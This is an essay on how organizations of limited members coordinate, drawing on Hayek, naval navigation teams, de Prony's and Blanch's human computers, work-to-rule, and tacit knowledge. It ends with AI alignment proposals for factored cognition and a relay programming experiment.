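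Hayek's example is tin. If a mine closes or someone discovers a profitable new use for the metal, a few people learn of this directly and start buying tin elsewhere, which pushes up its price. Other users use less or switch to substitutes. The substitutes become scarcer and their prices rise too, so the people who use them also adjust. Soon people in thousands of businesses are saving tin, and hardly any of them know why. Hayek wrote that this works because people's "limited individual fields of vision sufficiently overlap".

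If Hayek was right, a central planner's problem is a lack of information, so replacing many bounded minds with one much more intelligent general mind would leave most of that problem unsolved. The strength of this argument today depends on how hard it is to report local knowledge. Sensors and booking systems now record some of what only the shipping agent knew in 1945, and a central planner could read those records. They are less likely to include a foreman's observation that a machine sounds slightly wrong.

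A price leaves out the reasons behind it. For tin this is mostly a strength, because users should use less tin whether a mine has closed or demand has grown. But a manufacturer considering redesigning a product to use aluminum would want to know whether the shortage comes from a two-week strike or an empty mine. Prices for delivery next year help a little. Hayek also accepted that adjustments are never perfect, and that prices work less well the more rigid they are.

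Prices mostly help an organization deal with outsiders. Hayek observed that even a large, highly mechanized factory relies on the market for roof tiles and stationery. ASML can order from thousands of suppliers without learning where each gets its steel. Inside an organization, budgets can partly replace prices, since a team with two million dollars to spend doesn't need to know which other projects wanted the money. But a manager sets the budget, and there are no buyers and sellers to correct it if the manager misjudges what the money could do elsewhere.

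### Routines that outlast the people who made them

Hayek remarked that people constantly use rules and symbols they don't understand, and so benefit from knowledge they don't have themselves. Organization theorists have studied such rules as routines. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) describes much of what people do at work as ready-made programs that a signal sets off. When the alarm sounds in a fire station, the firefighters have already settled who will drive, so they can save their attention for the fire.

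Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982) treats routines as an organization's memory. When a firm fills an order, for example, a clerk checks the customer's credit and stamps the order form. The stamp signals someone in the warehouse to fetch the goods, and a full pallet signals the driver to load the truck. Each person knows one job and can recognize the signal to start it. There may be no one who knows the full sequence, and no manual that describes it, but it happens every day because each person's finished work prompts the next person to begin.

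Routines can preserve lessons that no member remembers. A hospital pharmacy may require two signatures for a certain drug because of an accident twenty years ago. The people who saw the accident have retired, but a new pharmacist who has never heard of it will still ask for the second signature.

This kind of memory has drawbacks. If nobody remembers the reason for a rule, nobody can safely judge when to drop it. Nelson and Winter held that organizations remember largely by doing, so a routine they stop using gradually disappears, even if it is still in the manual. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes a "competency trap", in which an organization gets good results with an inferior procedure, keeps practicing it, and never gains enough experience with a better one to find out that it is better.

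### Voting and backup

Everything so far works only if members do their own parts correctly, and people make mistakes. One remedy is to give several members the same job and compare their answers. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how much this can help. Suppose that an odd number *n* of voters choose between two answers, and that each voter independently picks the right one with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is

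*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where the sum runs over every majority *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters from *n*.

Majority voting amplifies the voters' existing tendency to be right or wrong. If three voters are each independently right 60 percent of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With 101 such voters, the probability rises to about 0.98. But if each voter is right only 40 percent of the time, a majority of 101 is right only about 2 percent of the time.

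Condorcet's formula assumes somebody counts the votes correctly. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine when any component can fail, including those that count the votes. He proposed keeping several copies of each signal and taking repeated majority votes, before errors could build up.

Majority voting can keep small errors from accumulating. Suppose that 100 clerks pass along a yes-or-no message, and each accidentally reverses it 1 percent of the time. By the end, the message is wrong with probability 0.43, barely better than a coin toss. Suppose instead that each of the 100 stages has three clerks, who each hear all three clerks from the previous stage and pass on what the majority said, still reversing it by accident 1 percent of the time. The majority at the last stage is then wrong only about 3 percent of the time. The clerks are no more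 careful than before, but there are three times as many of them. Von Neumann found that in his design with three-way votes, voting no longer keeps errors under control once the voting components fail more than one time in six.

All these gains depend on voters making different mistakes. Suppose that half the time all 101 voters repeat the same newspaper, which is also right 60 percent of the time, and the rest of the time they judge independently. The majority is then right with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.79, and even a million voters could not raise it above 0.8. Kasparov's opponents had this problem because most of the 58,000 voters saw only the coaches' recommendations. AI systems that vote also have it if they are copies of one model. ATLAS and CMS gained more from pooling their results because they had built different detectors and calibrated them separately.

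### A navigation team at work

Most of these mechanisms appear together on the bridge of a warship. The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins sailed with US Navy navigation teams in the 1980s and described one of them in detail in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). Seifert and Hutchins write in *Learning from Error* that one person usually does all the navigation at sea. Near land, where the ship has less room to maneuver, the calculations can be too much for one person, and a team takes over.

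Charles Bazerman, reviewing Hutchins's book in a 1996 *Review Symposium*, described how a team of up to ten people finds the position of a helicopter carrier entering San Diego harbor. The team usually repeats the process every three minutes.

1. On a signal over the intercom, two bearing takers, one on each side of the ship, point their sights at three landmarks that the team has already chosen. A scale in the sight, connected to the ship's gyrocompass, shows the direction of each landmark.
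2. The bearing takers read out each direction as a three-digit number.
3. A recorder on the bridge writes the numbers in a log and repeats them aloud.
4. A plotter uses a tool like a protractor to draw a line on the chart for each landmark. The ship is where the lines meet.
5. Meanwhile another sailor measures the depth of the water, which the team can compare with the chart. The team also checks the position against radar and other instruments from time to time.
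6. The navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the results and give orders to the person at the helm.

The bearing takers need to recognize a landmark and read a scale at the right moment. They don't need to know where the ship is, and many treat the number as just three digits to report. The plotter turns those digits back into a direction but never has to see the landmark. The navigator understands the whole process from long experience but still works mainly from the chart and the log. Nobody is aware of everything going on at any given moment.

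Each person on the bridge can concentrate on one piece of the task because only a few digits per landmark pass between the pieces. Naval regulations and standard training supply the routines. The chart stores the knowledge of earlier surveyors, who may have died long before the plotter uses it. Prices play no part in coordinating the work.

The team also has plenty of backup. Two lines are enough to fix a position, but the plotter always draws three. The three lines usually form a small triangle instead of crossing at one point, and a large triangle means that at least one bearing is wrong. Seifert and Hutchins found that the teams they observed made surprisingly many errors but corrected virtually all of them, so the finished positions showed little sign of them.

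Promotion helps with this, apparently by accident. Newcomers start with the simplest jobs, gathering data, and later move on to processing it. A plotter who receives an odd number has therefore usually taken bearings before and can often guess what went wrong. The equivalent in Garicano's model would be for every manager to have already worked in the layer below.

But the backup weakens under a heavy workload. Seifert and Hutchins pointed out that people then make more errors and have less attention for noticing one another's. When everyone is overloaded at once, the resulting errors are also correlated. Some ships guard against this with an evaluator, who knows the whole procedure but only watches for errors. That leaves one fewer skilled person to do the work, so the remaining members may make more errors.

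An independent source of data is another safeguard. In a forum post, *The Technology of Team Navigation*, a mariner recalls that on Navy ships between 1972 and 1987 a second team plotted the position by radar at the same time. Fog that blinded both bearing takers would not stop the radar.

Narrow roles have a drawback here as well. Bearing takers often miss errors that they could catch if they thought about which way they were looking, such as reporting a southerly bearing for a landmark that is plainly to the north. Seifert and Hutchins suggested putting a full 360-degree dial in front of them as a reminder, which would make even this very small job more reliable by adding a little context.

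### When the gyrocompass failed

On one voyage, an engineering breakdown disabled the gyrocompass as the ship was entering harbor. The bearing takers could still measure the angle between a landmark and the ship's bow, but that was no longer enough to draw a line on the chart. For each landmark, somebody now had to work out

true bearing = compass heading + deviation + variation + relative bearing.

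The compass heading comes from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own metal, and variation for the difference between magnetic north and true north at that place. The relative bearing is the angle from the bow. If these are 320, 2, 14 and 50 degrees, they add up to 386, and subtracting 360 gives a true bearing of 26 degrees. The gyrocompass had made this arithmetic unnecessary. Now the team had to do it three times in every round, on a moving ship, and had to work out who should add which numbers and in what order.

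In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) reconstructed how they managed. The team tried various combinations of sums and people, rather chaotically, until it reached a stable arrangement. Each sailor adjusted to what the others were doing, and the adjustments added up to a system that nobody had planned. People usually assume that an outside expert, or the group itself after some reflection, designs a new way of working, but Hutchins concluded that the organization had discovered the new division of labor before any of its members did.

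This is striking evidence that a group can solve a problem no member has solved, though it rests on one incident and one researcher's reading of it. The sailors also went beyond their listed duties when they recognized that the old procedure had stopped working, took over parts of one another's jobs and learned a new calculation under pressure. A team of people who could only read a scale or draw a line might never have found the new arrangement.

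### What the task has to be like

None of these mechanisms works for every task. Passing exceptions up to a manager works only when they are rare and quick to explain. In Garicano's model, a manager who needs 0.1 of a period per question can serve 50 workers if they solve 80 percent of their problems themselves, but only ten if they can solve none. If each question takes half a period, as it may in research, the manager can serve only ten workers even if they solve 80 percent.

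Prices work only for goods that enough people trade. In 1962, NASA could look up the price of aluminum but not of a lunar lander, because there was no market for lunar landers. Routines work only for situations that recur in a recognizable form. Voting works only when several people can answer a question separately and somebody can compare their answers, which is easy with a compass bearing and very hard with the plot of a novel.

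Above all, the parts of the task must depend only weakly on one another. If everyone in a group of 100 has to coordinate with everyone else, there are 4,950 pairs of people who must stay in contact. If the group forms ten departments of ten, and each pair of departments needs only one point of contact, there are 495. Most of those pairs are in the same department, and probably sit close enough to ask each other directly.

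Strong links between pieces also create more work, and beyond a certain point they make the task impossible to finish. Suppose that each change to one piece forces *r* further changes in other pieces, on average. Those changes force more, so a single change leads to 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1 / (1 − *r*) changes in total. The total is 1.25 when *r* is 0.2 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the teams never finish correcting one another's corrections.

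Engineers can lower *r* by deciding early how the pieces will connect. If two teams agree on a bolt pattern and a maximum weight, each can change anything else about its own piece. But they give up any better design that would need a different pattern, and somebody has to choose the pattern before either team knows much about its piece.

Even this works poorly for some tasks. In a rhyming poem, the meaning and last word of each line depend on the lines around it, so a translator who changes one rhyme may have to rewrite the whole stanza. If ten translators each took one line, they would spend most of their time coordinating with one another.

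## Do organizations depend on their members being general intelligences?

The sailors who lost their gyrocompass got into harbor because each of them could do far more than the job required. Critics of the argument from organizations suspect that every organization relies on such extra ability, mostly without anyone noticing. Clerks and soldiers understand ordinary language, know roughly how the world works and can tell when an instruction makes no sense. If a manager tells a clerk to send the Hendersons a final demand, and the clerk saw on the news that their house burned down last night, the clerk will check with the manager first, without having been told to watch for such exceptions.

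On this view, an organization's instructions leave out nearly everything its members need to know, and the members use their general intelligence to fill in the rest. Nobody has ever staffed a space agency with people who could do only their jobs, so nobody knows whether such an agency could work.

If the critics are right, an organization whose members use very little of their ability should fail, and any organization should suffer badly when its members stop using their judgment. There are historical examples of both situations.

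### Logarithms made like pins

In the 1790s the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge new set of mathematical tables for the metric system, which divided the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90. Most of the entries were logarithms, which saved astronomers and surveyors a great deal of work by turning multiplication into addition. In an 1824 talk, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, de Prony recalled that with the usual methods he could not hope to live long enough to finish.

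Then de Prony came across Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* in a second-hand bookshop and opened it at the passage on making pins. In that chapter, *Of the Division of Labor* (reproduced on Econlib), Smith describes how the trade was divided into about 18 operations, such as drawing out the wire, cutting it and sharpening the point. Smith had seen a poorly equipped workshop where ten men could make more than 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. Working alone and without training, none of them could have made twenty in a day. De Prony decided to divide the work of producing logarithms in the same way.

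Four or five leading mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight planners, experienced in turning formulas into numbers, worked out the top line of each sheet. Between 70 and 80 adders then filled in the other 99 lines. The adders had to write legible figures and know how to add and subtract, but hardly any understood the theory behind the work.

The adders could manage with so little because of the method of differences, which is easiest to see in a table of squares.

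| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

The first difference is the gap between a square and the next square. The second difference is the gap between one first difference and the next, which for squares is always 2. An adder who has the top row can write every later row by adding to each entry the one on its right. The top row is 1, 3, 2, so the next row is 1 + 3 = 4, 3 + 2 = 5, and 2 again. The adder never multiplies and doesn't need to know that the first column contains squares.

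The same trick works for any polynomial, meaning a sum of powers such as *x*³ + 2*x*, although higher powers need more columns. Over a short stretch, a polynomial can approximate logarithms very closely, so de Prony's sheets had four or five columns of differences for most of the logarithms.

The planners had to know how far they could trust the approximation. Suppose the fourth difference is wrong by one unit and every row repeats the error. After *n* rows, the main column is wrong by C(*n*, 4) units, the number of ways to choose four things from *n*, which is about 3.8 million by the 99th row. The planners therefore had to decide how many spare digits to carry and when to start again with fresh numbers, while the adders could do their work without considering any of this.

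Each adder did 900 to 1,000 sums a day, and the workshop did every calculation twice. By de Prony's account, it produced about 2.3 million numbers in less than two years, at most 1 percent of them directly from formulas. The astronomer Jean-Baptiste Delambre tested the tables for months and praised their accuracy, though nobody published them in full. De Prony also reported that the sheets with the fewest errors came from the adders with "the most limited intelligence". He gave no counts, so this is only an impression, but it is the opposite of what the critics would expect.

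The English mathematician Charles Babbage concluded that a machine could do the adders' job. In *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832), he explained that dividing labor lets an employer buy exactly the amount of skill each step needs, so that no mathematician spends time on simple arithmetic. He had already built a small engine that handled two columns of differences. In a paper reprinted in *Babbage's Calculating Engines* (2010), he reported using it repeatedly to make tables of squares, almost as fast as an assistant could write them down. Gears have no common sense, so the adders' role didn't require any, and the objection is therefore false as a claim about every role in every organization.

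### Black pencils and red pencils

In 1938 the US government set up the Mathematical Tables Project in New York to employ people who had lost their jobs in the Depression. The historian David Alan Grier told Washington Technology in *Survival Guide* (2005) that some recruits did not understand negative numbers and most did not understand division. According to *Prehistory*, an account by the US standards agency NIST, the staff grew to about 450. Most of them only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and only one or two divided.

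The project used black and red pencils to keep positive and negative numbers apart. A sign on the wall gave the rules that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. Anyone who had to add a black number to a red one handed the sheet to Group 2. This is a version of Garicano's hierarchy without its most generous assumption, that workers can judge which problems are too hard for them. Here they could recognize a hard problem by the colors of the numbers.

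Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics and had been keeping the books for a hat store, designed the calculations. Grier describes her methods in *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, an article for the Mathematical Association of America. She soon learned that repeating every sum two or three times was not enough, because people who use the same technique tend to make the same mistakes. So she also had the staff take the differences between successive entries in finished columns. If somebody writes 26 instead of 25 in a table of squares, the second differences run 2, 2, 3, 0, 3, 2 when they should all be 2, and the irregular values show where to look. Readers found few errors, if any, in the published tables, according to *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a short history by the NSA, the US codebreaking agency.

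During the Second World War the project took on navigation tables, ballistics and calculations for the atomic bomb. The adders still did only addition, but they helped to produce a much wider range of things. This is good evidence for the argument from organizations, because the members did bounded work and the whole could still take on new subjects. Blanch removed units, physical descriptions and other clues from secret worksheets so that the staff could not guess what problem they were solving. This is uncomfortable, because staff who didn't know they were working on a bomb had no chance to object to it.

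### Where did the generality go?

The historian of science Lorraine Daston thinks the planners in de Prony's workshop deserve more attention. Most accounts concentrate on the adders, because they lead to Babbage's engine and eventually to the computer. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, Daston credits the planners with breaking very advanced mathematics into thousands of small, explicit steps. She calls this skill "analytical intelligence" and finds it in observatories, insurance companies and railway offices over the next century and a half.

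Dividing a skilled job among several people took a great deal of preparation at the British *Nautical Almanac*, which published astronomical tables for sailors. The superintendent used to tell one experienced man to "Do the Moon Transit" and receive pages ready for the printer four or five months later. In the 1930s the office brought in calculating machines and cheaper staff. Six or seven people then shared the same job, and the superintendent had to give them 100 to 120 different sets of instructions. Preparing the work took up 20 to 30 percent of the whole calculation. The new system still cost at least 20 percent less, mainly because the new staff earned so little.

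Blanch had 12 mathematicians for 450 human computers, or about one for every 38. De Prony's figures come to one skilled person for every six adders. A surviving staff list from late 1795 suggests his operation was smaller, with five mathematicians working on the tables and 18 computers and checkers, or one for every three or four. These organizations concentrated general ability in a few people, but they still needed a substantial amount of it. Blanch's mathematicians had to search the libraries of New York for methods scattered across astronomy, physics and electrical engineering, then turn them into worksheets, which required more than the ability to add.

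The people at the bottom also used abilities that their job descriptions left out. In 1931 psychologists tested women who operated calculating machines for a French railway. The operators could learn to move their hands automatically, but they had to stay focused to keep checking the machine and the names on the slips of paper. Daston writes that the machines moved the mental effort to other tasks and other people without removing it.

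Workers sometimes used their spare ability to invent things. Smith tells of a boy whose job was to open and close a valve on an early steam engine. He tied the valve's handle to another part of the machine with string, so that the valve worked by itself and he could go and play. Historians doubt this story, but Mary Clem's case is better documented. Clem, a human computer at Iowa State's statistical laboratory, had only a high-school education, yet she devised her own system of "zero checks" for catching errors, The Christian Science Monitor reports. An organization whose members had no spare ability might run smoothly for years, but it would improve only when one of its planners noticed a possible improvement.

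Drexler's theory has a planner too, since the AI services in Drexler's 2019 report include "the service of developing new services". The other services can stay narrow because this one produces a new narrow service whenever a new kind of task turns up. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that a collection of specialists will meet a task none of them can do. But the service that develops the others is doing Blanch's job, and it is hard to see how that job could be narrow.

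### What happens when people follow every rule?

In a work-to-rule protest, employees do exactly what the rules require and nothing more. If organizations survive only because their members keep correcting bad instructions, such a protest should be devastating.

The best available figures on work-to-rule actions come from South Korea, and they show a fairly modest effect. KORAIL, the national railway operator, counted 11 such actions between 2019 and 2023, covering 178 days. The Korea Times (2024) reports that they delayed 1,122 trains by an average of 38 minutes, or about six trains a day. When the Seoul subway's largest union began a work-to-rule in November 2024, some trains ran slowly and some commuters arrived late, but Asia Business Daily found none of the massive disruption people had feared. Railways have had nearly two centuries to write down what can go wrong, and their rules evidently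 cover most of what happens on an ordinary day.

Telephone repair seems to depend more on judgment. In 2003 unions at the American phone company Verizon told members in a fact sheet, "Never use your own judgment—ask!" Labor Notes' *Working to Rule Builds Pressure from Within* (2005), written by a Verizon technician and union steward, reports that technicians then spent 20 minutes every morning checking the safety of their trucks. For slightly tricky jobs they called a manager and waited for the manager to arrive. Company policy was to keep customers updated, so they drove across town to do it in person and then drove back to the fault. The article gives no figures for lost output, and its author was on the union's side.

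Verizon's call center workers found it much harder to work to rule, because the company already scheduled and supervised every minute of their day. They had little discretion to withhold, so they put picket signs beside their desks instead. So even within one firm, some jobs depend heavily on unwritten judgment and others hardly at all.

A work-to-rule also isn't a clean test of what happens without judgment, because the protesters choose which rules to take literally and need to know the business well to find the ones that cause damage. A literal-minded worker with no grievance would do less deliberate damage but might do more accidentally. Motive matters under Ontario's labor law. Transit drivers who agree to follow the rules to the letter in order to slow down the service are on strike, according to The Law of Work, a Canadian legal website.

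### Judgment at the counter and on the beach

Some work is too varied for a rule book to cover. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described how teachers, police officers and welfare workers make policy through thousands of small decisions. The law may set a speed limit, but officers decide whom to stop and whom to let off with a warning, and for most drivers those decisions are the policy. Lipsky thought this discretion was sometimes harmful, because overworked staff also use it to cope with their workload, for example by favoring the clients who are easiest to help.

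Bandiera, Best, Khan and Prat (2021), in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*, measured the value of such discretion in a field experiment in Pakistan. They worked with the government of Punjab and about 600 officials who bought everyday supplies for public offices. Officials given more freedom from the auditors who normally had to approve their purchases paid about 9 percent less for goods of the same quality. Apparently they knew where to find a good price, and the approval process had made it harder to get.

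Letting employees use their own judgment can also make results worse. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined 15 companies that had started testing job applicants but let managers overrule the test's recommendations. Managers who did so more often ended up with employees who left sooner. It seems that interviews often made managers more confident without giving them much useful information. Judgment is valuable when the person using it knows something the people who wrote the rules didn't, as when a purchasing official knows things about local suppliers that no auditor knows. General intelligence doesn't guarantee that kind of knowledge.

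Armies have long thought about this problem because battles often upset plans and orders arrive late. After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, Prussian officers gradually developed what armies now call mission command. A commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. Knowing why lets a lieutenant recognize when an order no longer serves its purpose.

The American landing at Omaha Beach shows the value of judgment when a plan fails. The Americans planned to leave the beach through a few small valleys, but the Germans had fortified these heavily and had stronger troops there than expected. Small groups, led by whichever officers and sergeants were still able to lead, climbed the bluffs between the valleys instead. It is hard to imagine soldiers with only the competence of de Prony's adders doing this. But armies don't want initiative everywhere. The crew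 of a nuclear missile silo, for example, has strict procedures so that nobody improvises.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason why instructions are never complete: "we can know more than we can tell". People recognize a friend's face among thousands without being able to say how, and nobody learns to ride a bicycle from a manual.

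In the early 1970s, researchers in British physics laboratories were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and detailed articles about it were available. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins reported that nobody managed to build a working laser from written sources alone. Those who succeeded had been in contact with people who already had one. Contact sometimes wasn't enough, and the experts often didn't know which details mattered.

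Tacit knowledge is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to run an organization entirely on worksheets, but it doesn't necessarily require a general mind. A program that recognizes faces does something Polanyi said people can do but can't explain, and it can do nothing else. Because it learned from examples, its developers can't fully explain it either. Polanyi's point is therefore stronger evidence against relying on readable parts than against relying on narrow ones. That is still a difficulty for Drexler, who wants people to be able to inspect the parts, or at least their arrangement.

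### Ants and neurons

Supporters of the argument can reply that some capable natural systems are made of parts that are far from general. Ant colonies manage their food supply without any ant understanding it, and people understand English although none of their neurons do.

Goss, Aron, Deneubourg and Pasteels (1989) showed how this can work in *Self-organized Shortcuts in the Argentine Ant*. They connected a nest to a food source by a bridge with a short branch and a long one. Ants leave a scent as they walk and prefer to follow stronger scents. Those that happen to take the short branch get back sooner, so scent builds up there faster, and within minutes most of the colony is using it without any ant having to compare the two routes.

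In their model, if *A* ants have already taken one branch and *B* the other, the next ant takes the first branch with probability

(*A* + 20)² / ((*A* + 20)² + (*B* + 20)²).

At the start, both counts are zero and the chance of an ant going either way is one half. Once 60 ants have gone one way and 40 the other, the chance that the next ant follows the 60 is 80² / (80² + 60²) = 0.64. Each ant that follows makes the next more likely to do the same, so a small lead soon becomes a large one.

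The same process can trap the colony. When the experimenters offered only the long branch at first and added the short one half an hour later, most ants kept to the long branch because it already had so much scent. A person who saw the new branch would probably have tried it. Army ants that lose contact with their colony sometimes follow one another's scent in a circle until most of them die. They are following the rule that usually keeps them together, and none of them can notice that it has stopped working.

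The human brain is a far stronger case. It has about 86 billion neurons, and although each is a complicated cell, none can hold a conversation or learn a trade. Together they can do both, so a whole can be generally competent even when none of its parts are.

But a brain is a single opaque mind, which is what Drexler wants to avoid. Evolution and learning assembled it, and nothing in either process kept the result understandable. Knowing all the parts and how they connect is evidently far from having a design. Biologists published the wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they were still working out how those neurons produce its behavior.

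Computers look more promising, because people choose how to arrange the parts. A logic gate only turns a couple of electrical signals into another one, yet with enough gates an engineer can build a machine that runs any program. But the machine can't do accounting until somebody writes an accounting program, and that person plays the same role as de Prony's planners. Training can now replace much of the programmers' work, but then the competence is in an opaque learned core. So far, when very narrow parts have added up to something broadly competent, their arrangement has come either from general minds or from a process such as evolution or training, which leaves no readable plan.

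### How much must remain, and where?

The cases above suggest that an organization can remove most of the need for general intelligence from work that somebody has fully planned. It is much harder to remove that need from the planning, or from dealing with whatever the plan left out.

Planning is probably the easier of these to confine to a few roles. A worksheet is finished before anyone uses it, so other people can first test it on a problem with a known answer. The planner doesn't need to be present while the adders work, or to have authority over what they do. But a planner may still design something harmful that looks fine to the people checking it.

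Exceptions are harder to confine because somebody has to notice them first. The red and black pencils worked because Blanch knew in advance which sums would cause trouble. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had a job that looked almost as narrow, monitoring a satellite warning system and reporting what it detected. The system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five. He was right. The satellites had detected sunlight on clouds. His reasoning drew on knowledge of strategy that he didn't need for reading the screen, and nobody had flagged this warning in advance as an exception.

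One possible solution is to add members who have hardly any limits on their ability or information but can only watch and raise an alarm, like the evaluators on some Navy ships. This might keep general minds away from the controls, but the organization would still contain them, and someone would have to decide when to believe them. Today's teams of AI agents mostly avoid the problem by putting general language models in every role. A designer who doesn't want to do that would have to work out how much generality must remain, in which roles, and whether it will stay there.

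## What happens when people are held to small tasks without context?

One way to test how much an organization depends on its members' wider abilities is to make those abilities hard to use. In 2018 and 2019, AI alignment researchers tried something close to this by giving people small pieces of a problem and limiting how long they could work or how much of the rest they could see.

Researchers call this way of working factored cognition. It means splitting a thinking task into small pieces that can each be solved without knowing the whole. Someone working on any one piece of a hard physics problem shouldn't need to know that the problem involves physics. De Prony's adders worked like this, but mathematicians prepared their sheets, whereas in factored cognition the people who do the small pieces must also do the splitting.

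### A tree of people asking people

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the best-known version of the idea in 2016. A man called Hugh has to answer a question and can put smaller questions to a machine, which answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

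In one example, a question-answering system can't answer whether salt or sugar dissolves better in water. A person asks it how to measure this, then how much of each will dissolve in a liter. It answers 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so sugar is nearly six times as soluble. The system had the facts it needed to answer the original question but had never combined them.

Such a tree grows quickly. If each person asks five questions and there are six levels below the top, 19,531 people take part. If each person works for ten minutes, together they do about 3,255 hours of work, more than a year and a half of one person's full-time job.

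Christiano wanted to use this to train AI. Developers can collect many examples of what a sensible person does in a day, but very few of what the same person does in ten years. An AI that imitated the one-day examples might be weak but fairly trustworthy. Many copies of it, organized as a tree, could answer harder questions. Developers could then train a new AI to imitate the whole tree, and repeat the process. He hoped each round would add ability without adding a harmful goal.

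All this assumes that many short stretches of thinking can replace one long one. Whether they can is partly a question about people, and *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) argued that alignment researchers can answer such questions only by running experiments.

### Could enough limited people answer anything?

Some abilities are hard to split up. A bilingual person can translate a French sentence without being able to explain how, and several people who each see only part of the sentence will translate it worse. Christiano accepts such losses in *Universality and security amplification*. A tree that splits its tasks finely enough might end up with no knowledge of French and be left suggesting a dictionary.

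He cares more about whether members this limited would still be "universal". He imagines a person who can respond only to the billion most common questions, and asks whether enough copies of that person could form arbitrarily smart groups or would get stuck. He makes an exception for problems that require knowledge the group would need to look up. *Towards formalizing universality* raises the related possibility that some kinds of reasoning work even though humans fundamentally can't understand them.

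If Christiano's hope is right, there is a threshold of ability above which a group can make up for its members' limits by adding more members. Below it, adding members eventually stops helping. The similar threshold for computers is very low, since logic gates are enough.

Christiano also described a case that looks very hard for his own proposal. A group has to write a good textbook on general relativity, but each member lasts only one day and starts without ever having encountered calculus. Perhaps no member can learn general relativity in a day from that starting point. The group would then have to write correct sentences about a theory that none of its members understood.

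Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, made a similar point in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined members who each have only one day, start out knowing arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end of it. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. Calculus is hard to replace with a metaphor, and someone who didn't know calculus would be unlikely to think of a good one anyway.

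A group's members could succeed by following rules they don't understand, but then the competence would come from the rules, and the members' good intentions would do nothing to keep the result safe. Yudkowsky called such a group a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who produces Chinese sentences by following instructions without knowing any Chinese. Gertrude Blanch's staff were in this position when they did sums for the atomic bomb.

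Yudkowsky doubted that people of slightly below average intelligence who each lived for one day would ever invent the wheel. In comments on the text, Christiano agreed that the difficulties were real and that well-meaning members of a group could together carry out a harmful plan. But he expected that even people with little time would eventually reach good enough answers, and he thought an obvious way to persuade Yudkowsky was to "actually run the experiment."

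### Programming in ten-minute turns

Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans ran one such experiment from September to November 2018. They used problems from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require mathematics and programming. A simple one asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. They chose problems that they expected would take one of their players, working alone, 20 to 90 minutes each.

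In the experiment, players worked in relay. The first player had ten minutes to write notes in a shared document and code in a shared editor. Then a new player, who had seen none of this, took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody got the right answer. In a total of 48 hours of work, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four.

The longest chain had 41 players with ten minutes each, or nearly seven hours of work. They were trying to count numbers that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and in which neighboring digits differ by one. Their program kept a list of which digits had already appeared, but one line wrongly recorded the first digit as missing. The bug was still there when the last player finished. By then the code was so long that finding the bug in ten minutes was very hard.

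Some chains went better. On one problem, the players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer. On another, they came within a hundred-millionth of the right answer after 13 attempts. Project Euler marks such an answer wrong, just as it would a wild guess, so the players, like Simon's burglar with a lock that doesn't click, got no sign that they were close.

Chains of people can make progress without much understanding if they get better feedback. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, each person had a few tries at arranging weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. The wheels got faster along the chain, although people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the start. When people also passed on their theories, the next person could do worse, perhaps because the theory discouraged experiments.

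The relay players spent much of their time catching up. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and needing the whole turn to read it. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took ten minutes and didn't require understanding the full problem.

Time spent catching up can multiply the length of a relay. Suppose a problem needs *W* minutes of useful work, each turn lasts *T* minutes, and players spend *r* minutes of each turn catching up. The relay then takes *W* × *T* / (*T* − *r*) minutes. With ten-minute turns, a 60-minute problem takes two hours if catching up takes five minutes, and five hours if it takes eight. If it takes ten, the relay never finishes. With 30-minute turns and eight minutes of catching up, the same problem takes only about 82 minutes.

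Before anyone played, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah had expected the relay to take more than 50 times as long as one person on one of the harder problems, or over 1,500 turns. His intuition was that it would succeed only if an expert joined who could solve the whole problem in ten minutes. He later said he would have been much more hopeful about 30-minute turns.

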